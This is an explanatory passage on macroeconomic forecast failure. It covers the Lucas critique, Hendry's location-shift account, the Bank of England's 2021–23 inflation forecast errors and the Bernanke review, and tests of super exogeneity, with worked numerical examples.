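Sims raised a more basic objection in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), a draft of which Lucas and Sargent had already drawn on. Since data alone can't single out one structure, a modeller has to rule out the others beforehand. Economists call this identification, and in the large models they usually did this by leaving variables out of equations.

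When wages and unemployment affect each other, the data show only how the two move together. To measure how wages respond to unemployment, a modeller can assume that interest rates affect hiring but do not belong in the wage equation. Then, if interest rates rise and unemployment follows, any resulting change in wages must be a response to unemployment, and the modeller can measure it. If the assumption is false, the measurement is wrong, and collecting more data will not reveal the error.

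Sims found most of these assumptions incredible. For example, a union bargaining over next year's wage cares about next year's prices. If interest rates help to predict prices, the union has a reason to watch interest rates, and they belong in the wage equation after all. Lucas and Sargent showed that the large models contradicted their own restrictions in this way. The models' equations imply that a sensible forecaster of inflation would use many variables. Yet nearly all the modellers assumed that people forecast inflation from a few of its own past values, with weights that add up to one, an assumption that no economic principle implies.

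The list of exogenous variables had a similar weakness. Modellers treated the money supply as exogenous because the government could set it without regard to the economy. For statistical purposes, the money supply was exogenous only if the government had actually set it that way during the sample period. If the government had increased the money supply whenever unemployment rose, the estimates would mix up the effects of policy with its causes.

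Sims's alternative was the vector autoregression, a system in which each variable depends on the past values of all the variables. He estimated one for the United States and one for West Germany, each with six variables. Because every equation included all six, he could forecast without the disputed restrictions. He still needed some assumption to identify which movements policy had caused.

An unconditional forecast needs only the reduced form, so bad identification can't explain a bad one. It does undermine the advice to accept 4 per cent inflation, because that advice depended on knowing which way causation ran. The advice would have had this flaw even if the 1970s had been calm.

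Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist who discussed the paper at the conference, replied that the new theories relied on arbitrary restrictions too. In Lucas's account, a cobbler who sees the price of shoes rise makes more of them, because he doesn't yet know that all prices are rising. But if he first learns that the price of leather has risen, he will think his costs have gone up and make fewer. The theory works only if sellers learn the prices of what they sell before the prices of what they buy, and Friedman saw no evidence that they do.

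Friedman's other example was a well-known test in which Robert Barro found that only unanticipated money growth affected unemployment. No statistical office publishes a series for unanticipated money growth, so Barro had calculated what people anticipated from federal spending, unemployment and two past values of money growth. Friedman cited work by David Small showing that a different treatment of wartime spending changed the result. His reply removes much of the contrast Lucas and Sargent had drawn, though it doesn't justify the large models' restrictions.

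### Oil, expectations and the Phillips curve

Oil can raise inflation and unemployment together without changing anyone's behaviour. Add a term s to the Phillips curve of the worked economy, for the part of inflation that comes from dearer oil and food:

U = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation − s)

At first people expect 4 per cent inflation and get it, s is zero, and unemployment is 5 per cent. Then s rises to 6. If the central bank lets inflation rise to 8 per cent, unemployment rises to 6 per cent. If it holds inflation at 4 per cent, unemployment rises to 8 per cent. In the first case, an economist whose equation lacks s will predict unemployment of 3 per cent. The prediction is wrong even though the coefficient of 0.5 and expectations have not changed.

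Klein made this argument with the Wharton model, in an experiment Solow describes in *Summary and Evaluation*, his closing remarks at the conference. A fiscal stimulus raised both inflation and employment in the model, while an increase in food or oil prices raised inflation and lowered employment. Solow thought the standard models had failed because economists had spent decades refining their equations for spending and had neglected supply. He saw nothing in the record that "suggests suicide", and graded the models B, with some at B minus for their wage equations.

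Other Keynesians attributed the worst years to particular events. Alan Blinder, in *Economic Policy and the Great Stagflation* (1979), traced the double-digit inflation of 1974 mainly to food, energy and the end of price controls, each of which raised prices only once. Otto Eckstein, who had founded DRI, used its model to simulate the mid-1970s without the shocks and attributed much of the recession's depth to them. Perry (1980) went further, arguing that the mainstream models had correctly predicted the oil price's effect on inflation and unemployment, while models with flexible prices had not. On this account, the forecasts failed because of an exogenous variable that nobody had predicted.

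The main weakness of the account is that inflation and unemployment were already rising together in 1970. To keep the old Phillips curve, economists had to explain 1970 by unusual distortions in wages, 1972 by price controls and 1974 by oil. McNees notes that the natural rate theory explains 1970 and 1972 without special factors. People had grown used to higher inflation in the late 1960s, so a given rate of inflation no longer came with as much employment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted this in 1967 and 1968. But the early versions of their theory, in which people adjust their expectations gradually, could not easily explain 1973–75, or why inflation did not slow in the recovery that followed.

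Lucas's version, in which surprise inflation raises output, fits 1974 especially poorly. Professional forecasters badly underestimated inflation that year. If the public did too, unemployment should have been unusually low, but it rose from about 5 per cent to more than 7. Lucas and Sargent argued that adjustment costs can spread the effect of one surprise over several years. That would explain a long slump after a fall in inflation, but not why unemployment rose when inflation was unexpectedly high. A defender could say that higher oil prices had raised the natural rate of unemployment, but that concedes the Keynesians' main point.

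A third view was that the models had simply started with a bad long-run Phillips curve, which modelers could replace. In Gordon's first equations, the coefficients on past inflation added up to well below one, which implies a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. With data from the early 1970s, they added up to about one, which implies no lasting trade-off. Lucas's argument implies that the sum would rise, because inflation had become more persistent. But inflation had varied so little before the late 1960s that the first estimates may have been wrong all along, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

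By 1978 few economists defended a Phillips curve that made no allowance for expectations, and textbooks already included oil and food prices. Lucas and Sargent considered such repairs futile because the new coefficients would also change with policy. Solow thought the repaired models might hold up but refused to oversell them, because "you can almost always patch up a model after the fact". He wanted to see how they performed after the next unexpected event. Forecasters underestimated inflation in 1978–80, which was some evidence against the repaired models, though another oil shock accounts for part of those errors. Perry admitted that the inflation equations had been unstable and that economists did not fully understand why wage inflation had settled at a higher level after the 1960s.

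Most Keynesians accepted that policy can change behaviour but rejected the proposed solution. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) collects their responses. Modigliani said he had no objection in principle, only to particular applications. He doubted that many people knew how fast the money supply was growing, let alone what it implied for prices. Klein objected that rational expectations models use the same data twice, first to generate people's expectations and then to estimate how people act on them, without checking that the expectations are right. He wanted economists to study directly how people form expectations.

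### The Volcker disinflation

A clearer test of the critique began in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, announced that it would control the growth of money and let interest rates rise as high as necessary. The change was large, public and meant to last. Consumer price inflation fell from about 13 per cent in 1979 to about 4 per cent in 1982.

Under the rival theories, this should have caused different amounts of unemployment. Suppose the central bank in the worked economy, without oil, cuts inflation from 6 per cent to 2. If everyone believes the announcement, expected inflation falls at once and unemployment stays at 5 per cent. If people instead close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, unemployment goes to 7 per cent, then 6, then 5.5, and so on towards 5. The extra unemployment adds up to the equivalent of one percentage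 point for four years.

In a passage quoted in *Krugman on the Volcker Disinflation* (2015), Paul Krugman recalls that the models built on Lucas's work implied that unemployment would fall quickly once people realised that inflation really was coming down. Unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and was still above 7 per cent in 1984. If 6 per cent was normal, the excess unemployment over five years was equivalent to one extra percentage point for more than eleven years, while inflation fell by about nine points. The assumption of 6 per cent is debatable, and falling oil prices contributed to the disinflation, but under any reasonable allowance for both, reducing inflation still required substantial extra unemployment.

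In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* (1984), Olivier Blanchard tested whether a Phillips curve estimated on earlier data still held after 1979. If the new policy had changed how people formed expectations about wages and prices, inflation should have fallen faster than the equation predicted for the unemployment that occurred. Blanchard found no sign that the curve had shifted. An adviser who had used the old equation in 1979, with its allowance for past inflation, could have told the government roughly how much unemployment it would take to reduce inflation.

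This is good evidence against the claim that any change of policy makes the old equations useless, but weaker evidence against the critique itself, which applies only when people notice the change and believe it will last. The Federal Reserve had promised to fight inflation before and had given up when unemployment rose, so employers and unions had good reason to wait. Sargent argued in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) that a policy change works much faster when people believe it will last. He studied Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany after the First World War, where runaway inflation stopped almost at once when governments reformed both their budgets and their central banks. But few contracts fix wages in money for years ahead during a hyperinflation, so those cases are weak evidence of how fast American wages could have adjusted.

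### How much of the failure the critique explains

Lucas and Sargent claimed less than their rhetoric suggests. They called the neglect of changes in policy rules "one important reason" for the breakdown and did not estimate its share. Their most direct evidence was that formal tests found major shifts in the models' parameters. As an example, they cited a 1974 study by Muench, Rolnick and colleagues, which covered the Federal Reserve-MIT model and one from the University of Michigan. Such tests do not show whether expectations, a missing variable or a badly chosen equation caused the shifts.

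Lucas's critique is most persuasive for the period before the oil shock, when the advice to accept 4 per cent inflation did not account for its effect on expectations. Friedman and Phelps had argued for adding expectations to the Phillips curve, and doing so corrected most of that error. For 1973–75, oil and food prices explain more of the models' failure, and the critique adds little. Lucas also claimed that the corrected equation would fail when policy changed again, but it held after 1979.

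The Keynesians generalised from this last result. In a later historical study, Sergi and several co-authors report that the Keynesians considered their parameters stable across the 1970s and the years that followed, and thought supply shocks a simpler explanation of stagflation. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly concludes that, with small changes, the models continued to track the economy usefully until after 2009. However, the equations in use in 1970 were not stable, and these judgements concern models that economists repaired once they knew what had gone wrong.

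One of the two remaining disagreements is about how much of the inflation after 1973 was due to oil, and how much to the public no longer expecting the Federal Reserve to resist inflation. An oil shock raises the price level once. Inflation stays high afterwards only if wages follow prices and the central bank allows it, and both may depend on what people expect of policy.

The other question is why the Phillips curve stayed stable after 1979. It may have held because wages and prices respond slowly whatever people believe, or because few people believed Volcker would reduce inflation. The old equation forecasts equally well in either case, but only the second explanation implies that a central bank with a better reputation could have reduced inflation with less unemployment. To decide between them, economists would need to know what employers and workers expected at the time, the kind of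 evidence Klein had asked for.

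## Shifts in long-run levels as a cause of forecast failure

The constant in an equation can also move for reasons unrelated to policy, as it would after the hospital opened in the electricity example. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000), the British econometrician David Hendry argues that unexpected location shifts of this kind cause most forecast failure, by which he means that forecasts become significantly worse than a model's past record had led its users to expect. He concludes that a failed forecast need not show, as Lucas's critique would suggest, that people have changed their decision rules. The model may still be a good guide to the effects of policy.

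### A long-run mean that moves from 2 to 6

Suppose that inflation y, in per cent, follows

y(t) = 0.2m + 0.8y(t−1)

plus a random shock each quarter. The long-run mean is m, and y closes a fifth of its distance from m every quarter. For years m has been 2, and an economist has estimated the equation perfectly as y(t) = 0.4 + 0.8y(t−1). Then m moves to 6 and nobody notices. The table leaves out the random shocks, and every forecast in it looks one quarter ahead.

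| Quarter after the shift | Actual y | Old model | No-change forecast | Old model plus its last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 2.64 | 2.80 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 3.15 | 3.44 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 4.36 |
| Many quarters later | 6.00 | 5.20 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The old model's next-quarter forecasts are 0.8 too low from the first quarter onwards. New data don't help, because each forecast starts from the latest figure and moves back towards 2. Longer forecasts are worse. Once y has reached 6, the model predicts 5.2 for the next quarter, 3.6 for a year ahead and 2 in the long run.

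The no-change forecast, which repeats the latest figure, contains no economics. It lags while y is rising, but its errors then shrink to zero. If a model matches the economy exactly, the variables that cause inflation will always forecast it at least as well as variables that don't. Hendry points out that nobody can prove this for a model that is wrong in some respect, as every macroeconomic model is. After a location shift, a rule with no causal content can beat a carefully estimated model.

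### Eight sources of error

Hendry and Michael Clements, another British econometrician, developed a classification of the sources of forecast error to find out which ones do lasting damage. The version in Hendry's paper has eight parts. The most important distinction is between sources that push forecasts in one direction and those whose errors cancel out over time.

| Source of error | Effect on the average error |
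|---|---|
| The mean has changed | One-sided, and larger at longer horizons |
| The slope has changed | None, if the mean is the same |
| The form of the model gives the wrong mean | None, if the model fits past data and its constant was free to vary |
| The form of the model gives the wrong slope | None |
| The estimate of the mean is imprecise | None over many samples, though one unlucky sample can do harm |
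| The estimate of the slope is imprecise | None, if shocks are symmetrical |
| The latest figure is wrong | One-sided until statisticians correct the figure |
| New shocks arrive | None, but the spread grows with the horizon |

For a forecast h quarters ahead, a change in the mean from m to m* adds an error of

(1 − 0.8^h) × (m* − m)

This is 0.8 one quarter ahead, 2.4 a year ahead and 4 in the long run. It doesn't depend on the current value of y.

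A change in the slope, unlike a change in the mean, causes forecast errors that average zero. Suppose the mean stays at 2 but the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so y now closes half its distance from the mean every quarter. When y is 3, the old model predicts 2.8 and the right forecast is 2.5. When y is 1, the old model predicts 1.2 and the right forecast is 1.5. The errors are 0.3 in opposite directions, and at 2 there is no error. They cancel on average because y spends about as much time below its mean as above it.

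However, the mean stays at 2 only if the constant rises from 0.4 to 1 when the slope falls. If the constant remains at 0.4, the mean drops to 0.8 and the forecasts become one-sided. The offsetting change comes naturally when every variable is measured as a deviation from its own average. Otherwise nothing guarantees it, so a change in behaviour will often move the mean too.

When the means don't change, a change in slopes hardly affects forecasts and can be very hard to detect. Hendry simulated a two-variable economy a thousand times, for 120 periods each, and reversed the sign of three of the four slopes halfway through. At best, standard tests for a change in the parameters detected the reversal in fewer than a quarter of the runs. When he fitted one model to the whole period, some of its estimates of how the variables respond to a shock had the wrong sign for one half or the other, so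 policy advice based on them could be the opposite of what was needed.

Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, reaches the same ranking without assuming a particular kind of model. However, the evidence that location shifts are common is partly indirect. Forecast failure happens regularly, so Hendry infers that the shifts that cause it do too. This follows only if the other seven sources of forecast error do as little harm in real forecasting as they do in the classification.

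### Correcting the constant

The last column of the first table applies an add factor, or intercept correction, equal to the previous quarter's error. In the example, one error is enough to correct the model. If the forecaster leaves the add factor of 0.8 in the equation, the constant becomes 1.2 and the long-run forecast becomes 6.

*The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2008) also discusses differencing, which means modelling the change in a variable instead of its level. The simplest version predicts that next quarter's change will equal this quarter's. In the example, this version forecasts 3.60 for the second quarter and 4.08 for the third, both slightly too high. The equation no longer contains a long-run mean, so a shift in the mean can't distort its forecasts for long.

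These devices make forecasts less accurate when nothing has shifted. Suppose that m is still 2, and a random shock of 1 has just lifted y from 2 to 3. The uncorrected model predicts 2.8 for the next quarter, which is right on average. The corrected model adds last quarter's error of 1 and predicts 3.8. If the forecaster keeps adding 1 every quarter, the long-run forecast rises from 2 to 7.

If there is no shift, correcting every quarter adds the previous quarter's noise to each forecast. This doubles the variance of the one-quarter error, so the typical error grows by about 41 per cent. The correction is worthwhile if the one-quarter error that the shift causes, 0.8 here, is larger than the standard deviation of the shocks. Using the average of the last four errors reduces the increase in the typical error to about 12 per cent, but the full correction then takes a year. After a single bad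 quarter, nobody can be sure whether there has been a shift.

Hendry cites a 1997 study in which Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen compared forecasts from the Norwegian central bank's model with those from other methods. They first forecast twelve quarters from a single starting point. The bank's model did well, partly because it was given the actual future values of its exogenous variables, and the simplest differenced forecast did worst. When they instead forecast the same period in three four-quarter stretches, starting afresh each time, the simplest differenced forecast was the most accurate more often than any other method. Robust methods like this one can adjust to a recent shift each time they are restarted, but their starting errors grow over a long forecast.

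### How far this answers Lucas

Hendry replies to Lucas that people in the economy can't foresee location shifts any better than professional forecasters can, so sensible people will also use robust rules, such as expecting last year's inflation to continue. They keep using the same rule when policy changes, though the forecasts it produces change.

Suppose unemployment is 5 − 0.5 × (this year's inflation − last year's inflation). If the government raises inflation from 2 to 6 per cent, unemployment falls to 3 per cent for a year and then returns to 5. An economist who estimates this equation correctly will forecast both figures, even though the policy is new. This is consistent with the Phillips curve remaining stable after 1979, by which time it already allowed for past inflation. Hendry accepts that people may abandon their rule if inflation starts to accelerate steadily.

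He also objects that Lucas confuses a change in the policy rule with an ordinary move under the old rule, such as a rise in interest rates, which a model can allow for without any change in its parameters. Even when a new rule does change people's responses, the means may stay the same. The change would then be hard to detect and do little harm to forecasts, so it would be a poor explanation for their failure.

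Lucas's mechanism can cause a location shift, which is a difficulty for this reply. In the earlier example of a trade-off that disappears in use, the government's new policy changed the constant of the fitted line but not its slope. Hendry would classify this as a changed mean, and Lucas would say that people had responded to a new policy. Both descriptions are correct, since one concerns the form of the change and the other its cause. Hendry acknowledges in his conclusion that changed responses might cause such shifts.

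In Hendry's own simulation, tests for the critique missed a drastic change in behaviour more than three times out of four, so it is little comfort that economists have rarely detected the critique in data. Still, his argument shows that a forecast can fail for reasons unrelated to the critique, so an economist has to find the cause before drawing conclusions about the model.

Hendry's later work put more weight on the connection with policy. In *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) argue that most changes of policy regime involve location shifts. Policy agencies publish a story with each forecast and often base policy on that story. If the forecast fails, the story almost always fails too, and so does the case for the policy. They allow an exception for a policy variable that is super exogenous in the model, meaning roughly that its estimated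 effect stays the same when policymakers change how they set it.

### The inflation of 2021–2023

In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 7¼ per cent in April. It reached 11.1 per cent in October, according to the Economics Observatory. In December 2021, the European Central Bank's staff predicted that euro area inflation would average 3.2 per cent in 2022, but it averaged 8.4 per cent. At the US Federal Reserve, the median policymaker predicted inflation of 1.8 per cent for 2021 and, a year later, 2.6 per cent for 2022. Inflation on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure was above 5 per cent in both years, and each forecast was more than three percentage points too low.

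The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compares the Bank's record with those of other central banks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of inflation forecasts made one year ahead, in percentage points. The second row is for the average forecast of a panel of outside economists.

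| Forecaster | 2015–19 | 2020 Q1 to 2021 Q1 | 2021 Q2 to 2023 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |

Bernanke left the Federal Reserve out of this comparison because the timing of its published forecasts allows only one comparable figure a year.

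The Bank of England's forecast errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the outside panel. Bernanke concluded that global shocks were the main cause and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. The similarity of the errors is good evidence that the Bank was no worse than its peers. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because forecasters who share a mistaken assumption will also make similar errors. Bernanke recognised this possibility and wrote that any faults in method were common to central banks in general.

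A robust device would not have done better than the Bank. One such device is to predict that British inflation in a year's time will be the same as it is now. On the official quarterly figures, its typical error from the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023 would have been about 4.7 points, almost exactly the same as the Bank's. It would have been 7 points too low for the summer of 2022 and more than 6 points too high for the end of 2023. *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a 2025 paper, formally evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts and also found them still accurate relative to common benchmarks.

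### Energy prices, levels and behaviour

Oil prices rose by about 150 per cent between the start of 2021 and June 2022, and British gas prices rose by 520 per cent by August 2022. The Bank takes its assumptions about future energy prices from the futures markets, which did not predict these rises. Even a model with good equations would have forecast badly with these inputs. Bernanke thought the assumed paths of energy prices and interest rates had arguably built the large errors of 2021 into the forecasts.

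Another wrong input caused an error in the opposite direction. In August 2022 the Bank predicted inflation of about 13 per cent and a long recession. By convention it used only announced government policy, so it assumed that the government would do nothing more about household energy bills, although almost everyone expected it to act. The government limited the bills within weeks, and inflation peaked two percentage points below the forecast. Because the error came from this policy assumption, we can learn little from it about the equations.

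Energy prices cannot fully explain the errors in inflation forecasts. The United States was less exposed to the rise in gas prices than Britain or the euro area, yet its policymakers underestimated inflation by more than three percentage points two years in a row. To measure energy's share of the error, an economist can rerun the old forecasts with actual energy prices and see how much error remains. The Bank of England's reports had regularly discussed which errors came from wrong assumptions, and Bernanke wanted its staff to calculate more systematically how much of the error those assumptions caused.

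Location shifts are harder to find in this episode than Hendry's theory might suggest. The level of energy prices shifted, but a lasting rise in gas prices adds to annual inflation for only a year unless other prices and wages follow. British inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024. A forecaster who decided in 2022 that its long-run mean had risen to 6 or 10 per cent would have gone on to predict inflation far above what occurred.

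Even so, for two years the errors looked like those of the old model in the first table. One reason may be how fast forecasters expected inflation to fall. The Bank's main model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, fixed long-run inflation expectations at 2 per cent and tended to return the economy to normal too quickly. If mean inflation is 2 per cent and inflation has reached 10 per cent, the forecast for a year ahead is 5.3 per cent with a slope of 0.8 and 7.2 per cent with a slope of 0.9. Errors from a wrong slope cancel out only if inflation spends time on both sides of its mean. In 2022 inflation was far above its mean all year, so a wrong slope did as much harm as a wrong mean.

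It is uncertain how much of this was due to COMPASS, because by then the staff had come to rely less on it for the published forecast and more on other models and judgement.

Members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee came to believe that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly, and for longer, than their models allowed. They raised the forecasts of wages and prices by hand. People may well pay more attention to inflation when it is 10 per cent than when it is 2, which would be a change in their behaviour.

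Another possibility is that the models were wrong all along but did little damage while inflation was low and steady. Kanngiesser and Willems, in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, examined forecasts made since 2011 and found that the Bank had tended to underestimate the effect of real wage growth on inflation and had used a Phillips curve that was too flat. But their data include the very large errors after 2021, so the result can't show whether behaviour changed or the original estimates were poor.

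The timing suggests that energy assumptions explain most of the British errors while inflation was rising. Wages and slow adjustment probably matter more for 2023, when energy prices were falling but inflation stayed high for longer than forecasters had expected.

### What the Bank of England changed

Bernanke's most serious criticism was of the Bank's tools. Some of the software was out of date, and the staff had too little time to re-estimate and test their models. They started each forecast from the previous one and made small adjustments, so earlier judgements stayed in unless someone removed them. A correction that stays in for years can keep the forecast reasonable while hiding an equation that no longer works.

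Bernanke made twelve recommendations. He advised the Bank to replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it. He said the new framework should let long-run inflation expectations move away from the target, let wages and prices affect each other, and cover energy and supply in more detail. He also advised the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast, publish alternative scenarios beside it, and drop the fan charts that showed a range of probabilities around it. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed the review and thought its diplomatic language exposed deep-seated failings.

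The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve recommendations. In *Managing the present, shaping the future*, Clare Lombardelli, its deputy governor for monetary policy, described investment in tools and staff that would make scenarios more central to policymaking. In January 2026 the Bank published a *Forecast Evaluation Report* on what it could learn from its errors. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods behind that report. In its 2026 annual report, the Bank claimed good progress on the reforms and said more would follow over the following year.

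In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall back to around the target from April (*Monetary Policy Report*, 2026). War with Iran then made energy prices highly uncertain, and in its April report the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In the least inflationary one, oil and gas prices follow the futures markets, households cut their spending by more than past experience would suggest, and wages and prices do not respond further to the energy shock. Inflation peaks at a little over 3.5 per cent at the end of 2026 and then falls to slightly below 2 per cent.

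The futures prices were an assumption behind the central forecast in 2021, but in April 2026 they were part of one scenario among three, as was the assumption about wages. That month's *Monetary Policy Report* also included simulations of how interest rates might respond. If inflation turns out higher, the Bank can check which assumption failed. But policymakers can't tell from the scenarios which one is coming true, and the Bank's accuracy is harder to judge because one of three paths will usually end up fairly close to the outcome.

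### Robust devices and new policies

Robust devices can't produce scenarios, because they contain no model of how the economy responds to energy prices or interest rates. They also adapt only after a shift has happened. In the first table, all three forecasts miss the first quarter by 0.8. Someone who forecasts a year ahead has to wait longer for the benefit, because the forecasts already made for the coming year don't allow for the shift. A robust device helps forecasters avoid repeating a mistake, provided that the shift lasts. British inflation rose and fell too quickly for the no-change rule to help at a horizon of a year.

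The objection about policy is also correct, as Christ had already conceded for no-change rules. Suppose a government is considering a policy that would raise m from 2 to 6. The no-change forecast is 2 with or without the policy, so the estimated effect is zero. An intercept correction doesn't help either, because it adds the same amount to both forecasts and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

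Hendry accepts all this, and argues that forecasters should keep their forecasting and policy models separate. Hendry and Mizon (2012) likewise hold that sound policy advice requires an understanding of how the economy works, while accurate forecasts may not. They had earlier proposed combining the two kinds of model. Suppose that y has settled at 6 and the central bank is about to raise interest rates. According to the policy model, this will lower y by 0.5 next quarter. The robust forecast is 6, so the combined forecast is 6 less 0.5, or 5.5. The old model alone would give 5.2 less 0.5, or 4.7.

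The combination removes the error in the level, but the 0.5 still comes from the policy model. If the rise in interest rates is part of a new policy rule, people may respond differently from before, so Lucas's objection applies fully to the 0.5.

Economists can sometimes learn the size of a shift from an earlier one. Hendry gives the example of a 1978 model of British consumer spending. The model included terms for changes in purchase tax, added to deal with a forecast failure, and those terms later predicted the effects of value-added tax. In a model of British money demand, the shift during the First World War matched the one needed for the Second. In both cases economists could measure a similar earlier event, which they cannot do for a policy that no government has tried.

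## Statistical tests of whether parameters survive a regime shift

If a government has changed its policy before, economists can check whether an equation's parameters changed with it. Most of the terms for this come from Engle, Hendry and Richard's *Exogeneity* (1979), which *Econometrica* published in 1983.

### Weak exogeneity, invariance and super exogeneity

Let y be monthly car sales in thousands and z the interest rate in per cent. In country A, buyers look only at the current rate:

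y = 90 − 2z + u

In country B, the rate on a car loan can change later, so buyers also consider m, the average rate they expect over the coming years:

y = 100 − 2z − 2m + u

As long as the central bank keeps the average rate at 5 per cent, buyers in B expect 5 per cent and the data from both countries fit the line y = 90 − 2z, so no statistical method can distinguish the two countries. If the bank then raises the average to 8 per cent and buyers come to expect that rate, sales average 74,000 in A and 68,000 in B.

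The definitions start from the joint probability distribution of y and z, which one can always split into two parts:

D(y, z) = D(y | z; φ₁) × D(z; φ₂)

The conditional model, D(y | z; φ₁), gives the probabilities of different levels of sales at a given interest rate. φ₁ consists of the constant, the slope and the variance of the shock u. The marginal model, D(z; φ₂), gives the probabilities of different interest rates, and φ₂ includes the average rate.

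The interest rate is weakly exogenous if economists can calculate the parameters they want from φ₁ alone, and if knowing φ₂ would not narrow down the possible values of φ₁. They can then estimate the sales equation without modelling the central bank and lose no relevant information. Whether the rate is weakly exogenous therefore depends on what they want to know. In A, a lasting one-point rise in the rate lowers sales by 2,000, and the slope of the sales equation gives that figure. In B, the same rise lowers sales by 4,000, but the slope is still −2. Calculating the full effect in B also requires information about m, which belongs to the marginal model.

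The parameters φ₁ are invariant to a class C of changes in φ₂ if

∂φ₁/∂φ₂ = 0 for every φ₂ in C

The condition means that the sales equation stays the same whichever policy in C the bank adopts. This is true in A but not in B, where the constant is 100 − 2m and falls from 90 to 84 when the average rate m rises from 5 to 8.

The interest rate is super exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and φ₁ is also invariant. Economists can then estimate the sales equation on its own and use it to forecast the effect of any policy in C. Weak exogeneity alone isn't enough. Suppose the slope of sales on the current interest rate is −2 while the bank changes the rate slowly, but −1 once the bank starts moving it up and down every month. An economist could estimate the sales equation correctly under either policy without modelling how the bank sets the rate, but the estimate would be wrong once the bank switched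 to the other policy.

Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, connect these definitions to Lucas's argument. Suppose people respond to the expected part of z with coefficient β, while the slope of y on z within a regime is γ. The constant of the fitted equation then includes the term

(β − γ) × E(z)

where E(z) is the value of z that people expect. In country B, β is −4 and γ is −2. In the economy where higher inflation stopped lowering unemployment, β was 0 and γ was −0.5, which is why the constant rose from 6 to 8. The constant can survive a change in E(z) only if β and γ are equal.

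### Finding a break

The best-known test for a change in parameters is Gregory Chow's, from 1960. It requires a date. An economist fits the equation once to the whole sample and once to each side of the date, then compares the sums of squared errors (RSS). With T observations and k parameters, the statistic is

F = [(RSS_whole − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (T − 2k)]

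Separate equations always fit at least as well as one, so the economist tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. For example, suppose there are 80 observations and 2 parameters in each equation, and splitting the sample cuts the sum of squared errors from 100 to 90. F is then 4.2. If the parameters had not changed, F would exceed about 3.1 in only 5 per cent of samples, so the economist rejects stability.

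That threshold is valid only if the date comes from outside the data, such as the day of an announcement. Someone who looks at a graph and picks the most suspicious quarter will find breaks that aren't there. Donald Andrews solved this in 1993 by computing the statistic at every date in the middle of the sample and taking the largest. He then worked out how large it would get by chance. For a single parameter, the 5 per cent threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.7 if the search leaves out 15 per cent of the sample at each end. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks in 1998. Their method finds the dates that give the smallest sum of squared errors, and it adds another break only if that sum falls by more than chance would explain.

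Searching the sample for a break date, rather than choosing one in advance, keeps researchers from picking the date that gives the result they want, but it makes real breaks harder to detect. The search must also leave out the beginning and end of the sample, so it cannot detect a regime shift that happened last year.

### The test in four steps

To test super exogeneity in the car example, an economist would proceed as follows.

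1. Estimate an equation for the interest rate and show that it changed. In both countries the average rose from 5 to 8 per cent.
2. Estimate the sales equation on data from before and after the change together.
3. Add an indicator to the sales equation that is 0 before the change and 1 after it.
4. Test whether the indicator's coefficient is zero.

In country A the coefficient differs from zero only by chance, while in country B it is −6, which matches the fall in the constant. If the economist in B had stopped at the second step, the estimated slope would have been between −2 and −4, which is wrong for both a brief and a lasting rise in the rate.

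| Process for the interest rate | Sales equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Indicator near zero | Consistent with super exogeneity for this kind of change, if the test could have detected a failure |
| Changed | Indicator clearly not zero | Super exogeneity fails, or something else moved sales at the same time |
| Stable | Stable | No evidence either way, because there was no change to survive |
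| Stable | Changed | The cause is something other than a change in how the bank sets the rate |

A new-car tax introduced in the same month would produce the second pattern even in country A. Economists have used the first pattern as evidence against Lucas, whose argument implies that the constant should change.

Hendry and Santos automate the choice of indicators. They create a separate indicator for every observation, enter these in batches in the equation for z, and keep the statistically significant ones. They then add those to the equation for y. The economist therefore doesn't need to know in advance when policy changed or by how much.

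### Tests on actual data

Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed this kind of test in 1992. They worked out how changes in the process for z would affect the equation for y, and concluded that a test could detect Lucas's mechanism only if the change involved a location shift.

In the simulation where Hendry reversed most of the slopes but left the means unchanged, tests usually missed the change. Hendry and Santos find the same in equations that take one variable as given, the kind a super exogeneity test examines. When they instead keep the slopes fixed and change only the constants, the means shift and a Chow test detects the change almost every time, even though the constants move at most a twentieth as much as in their version with unchanged means.

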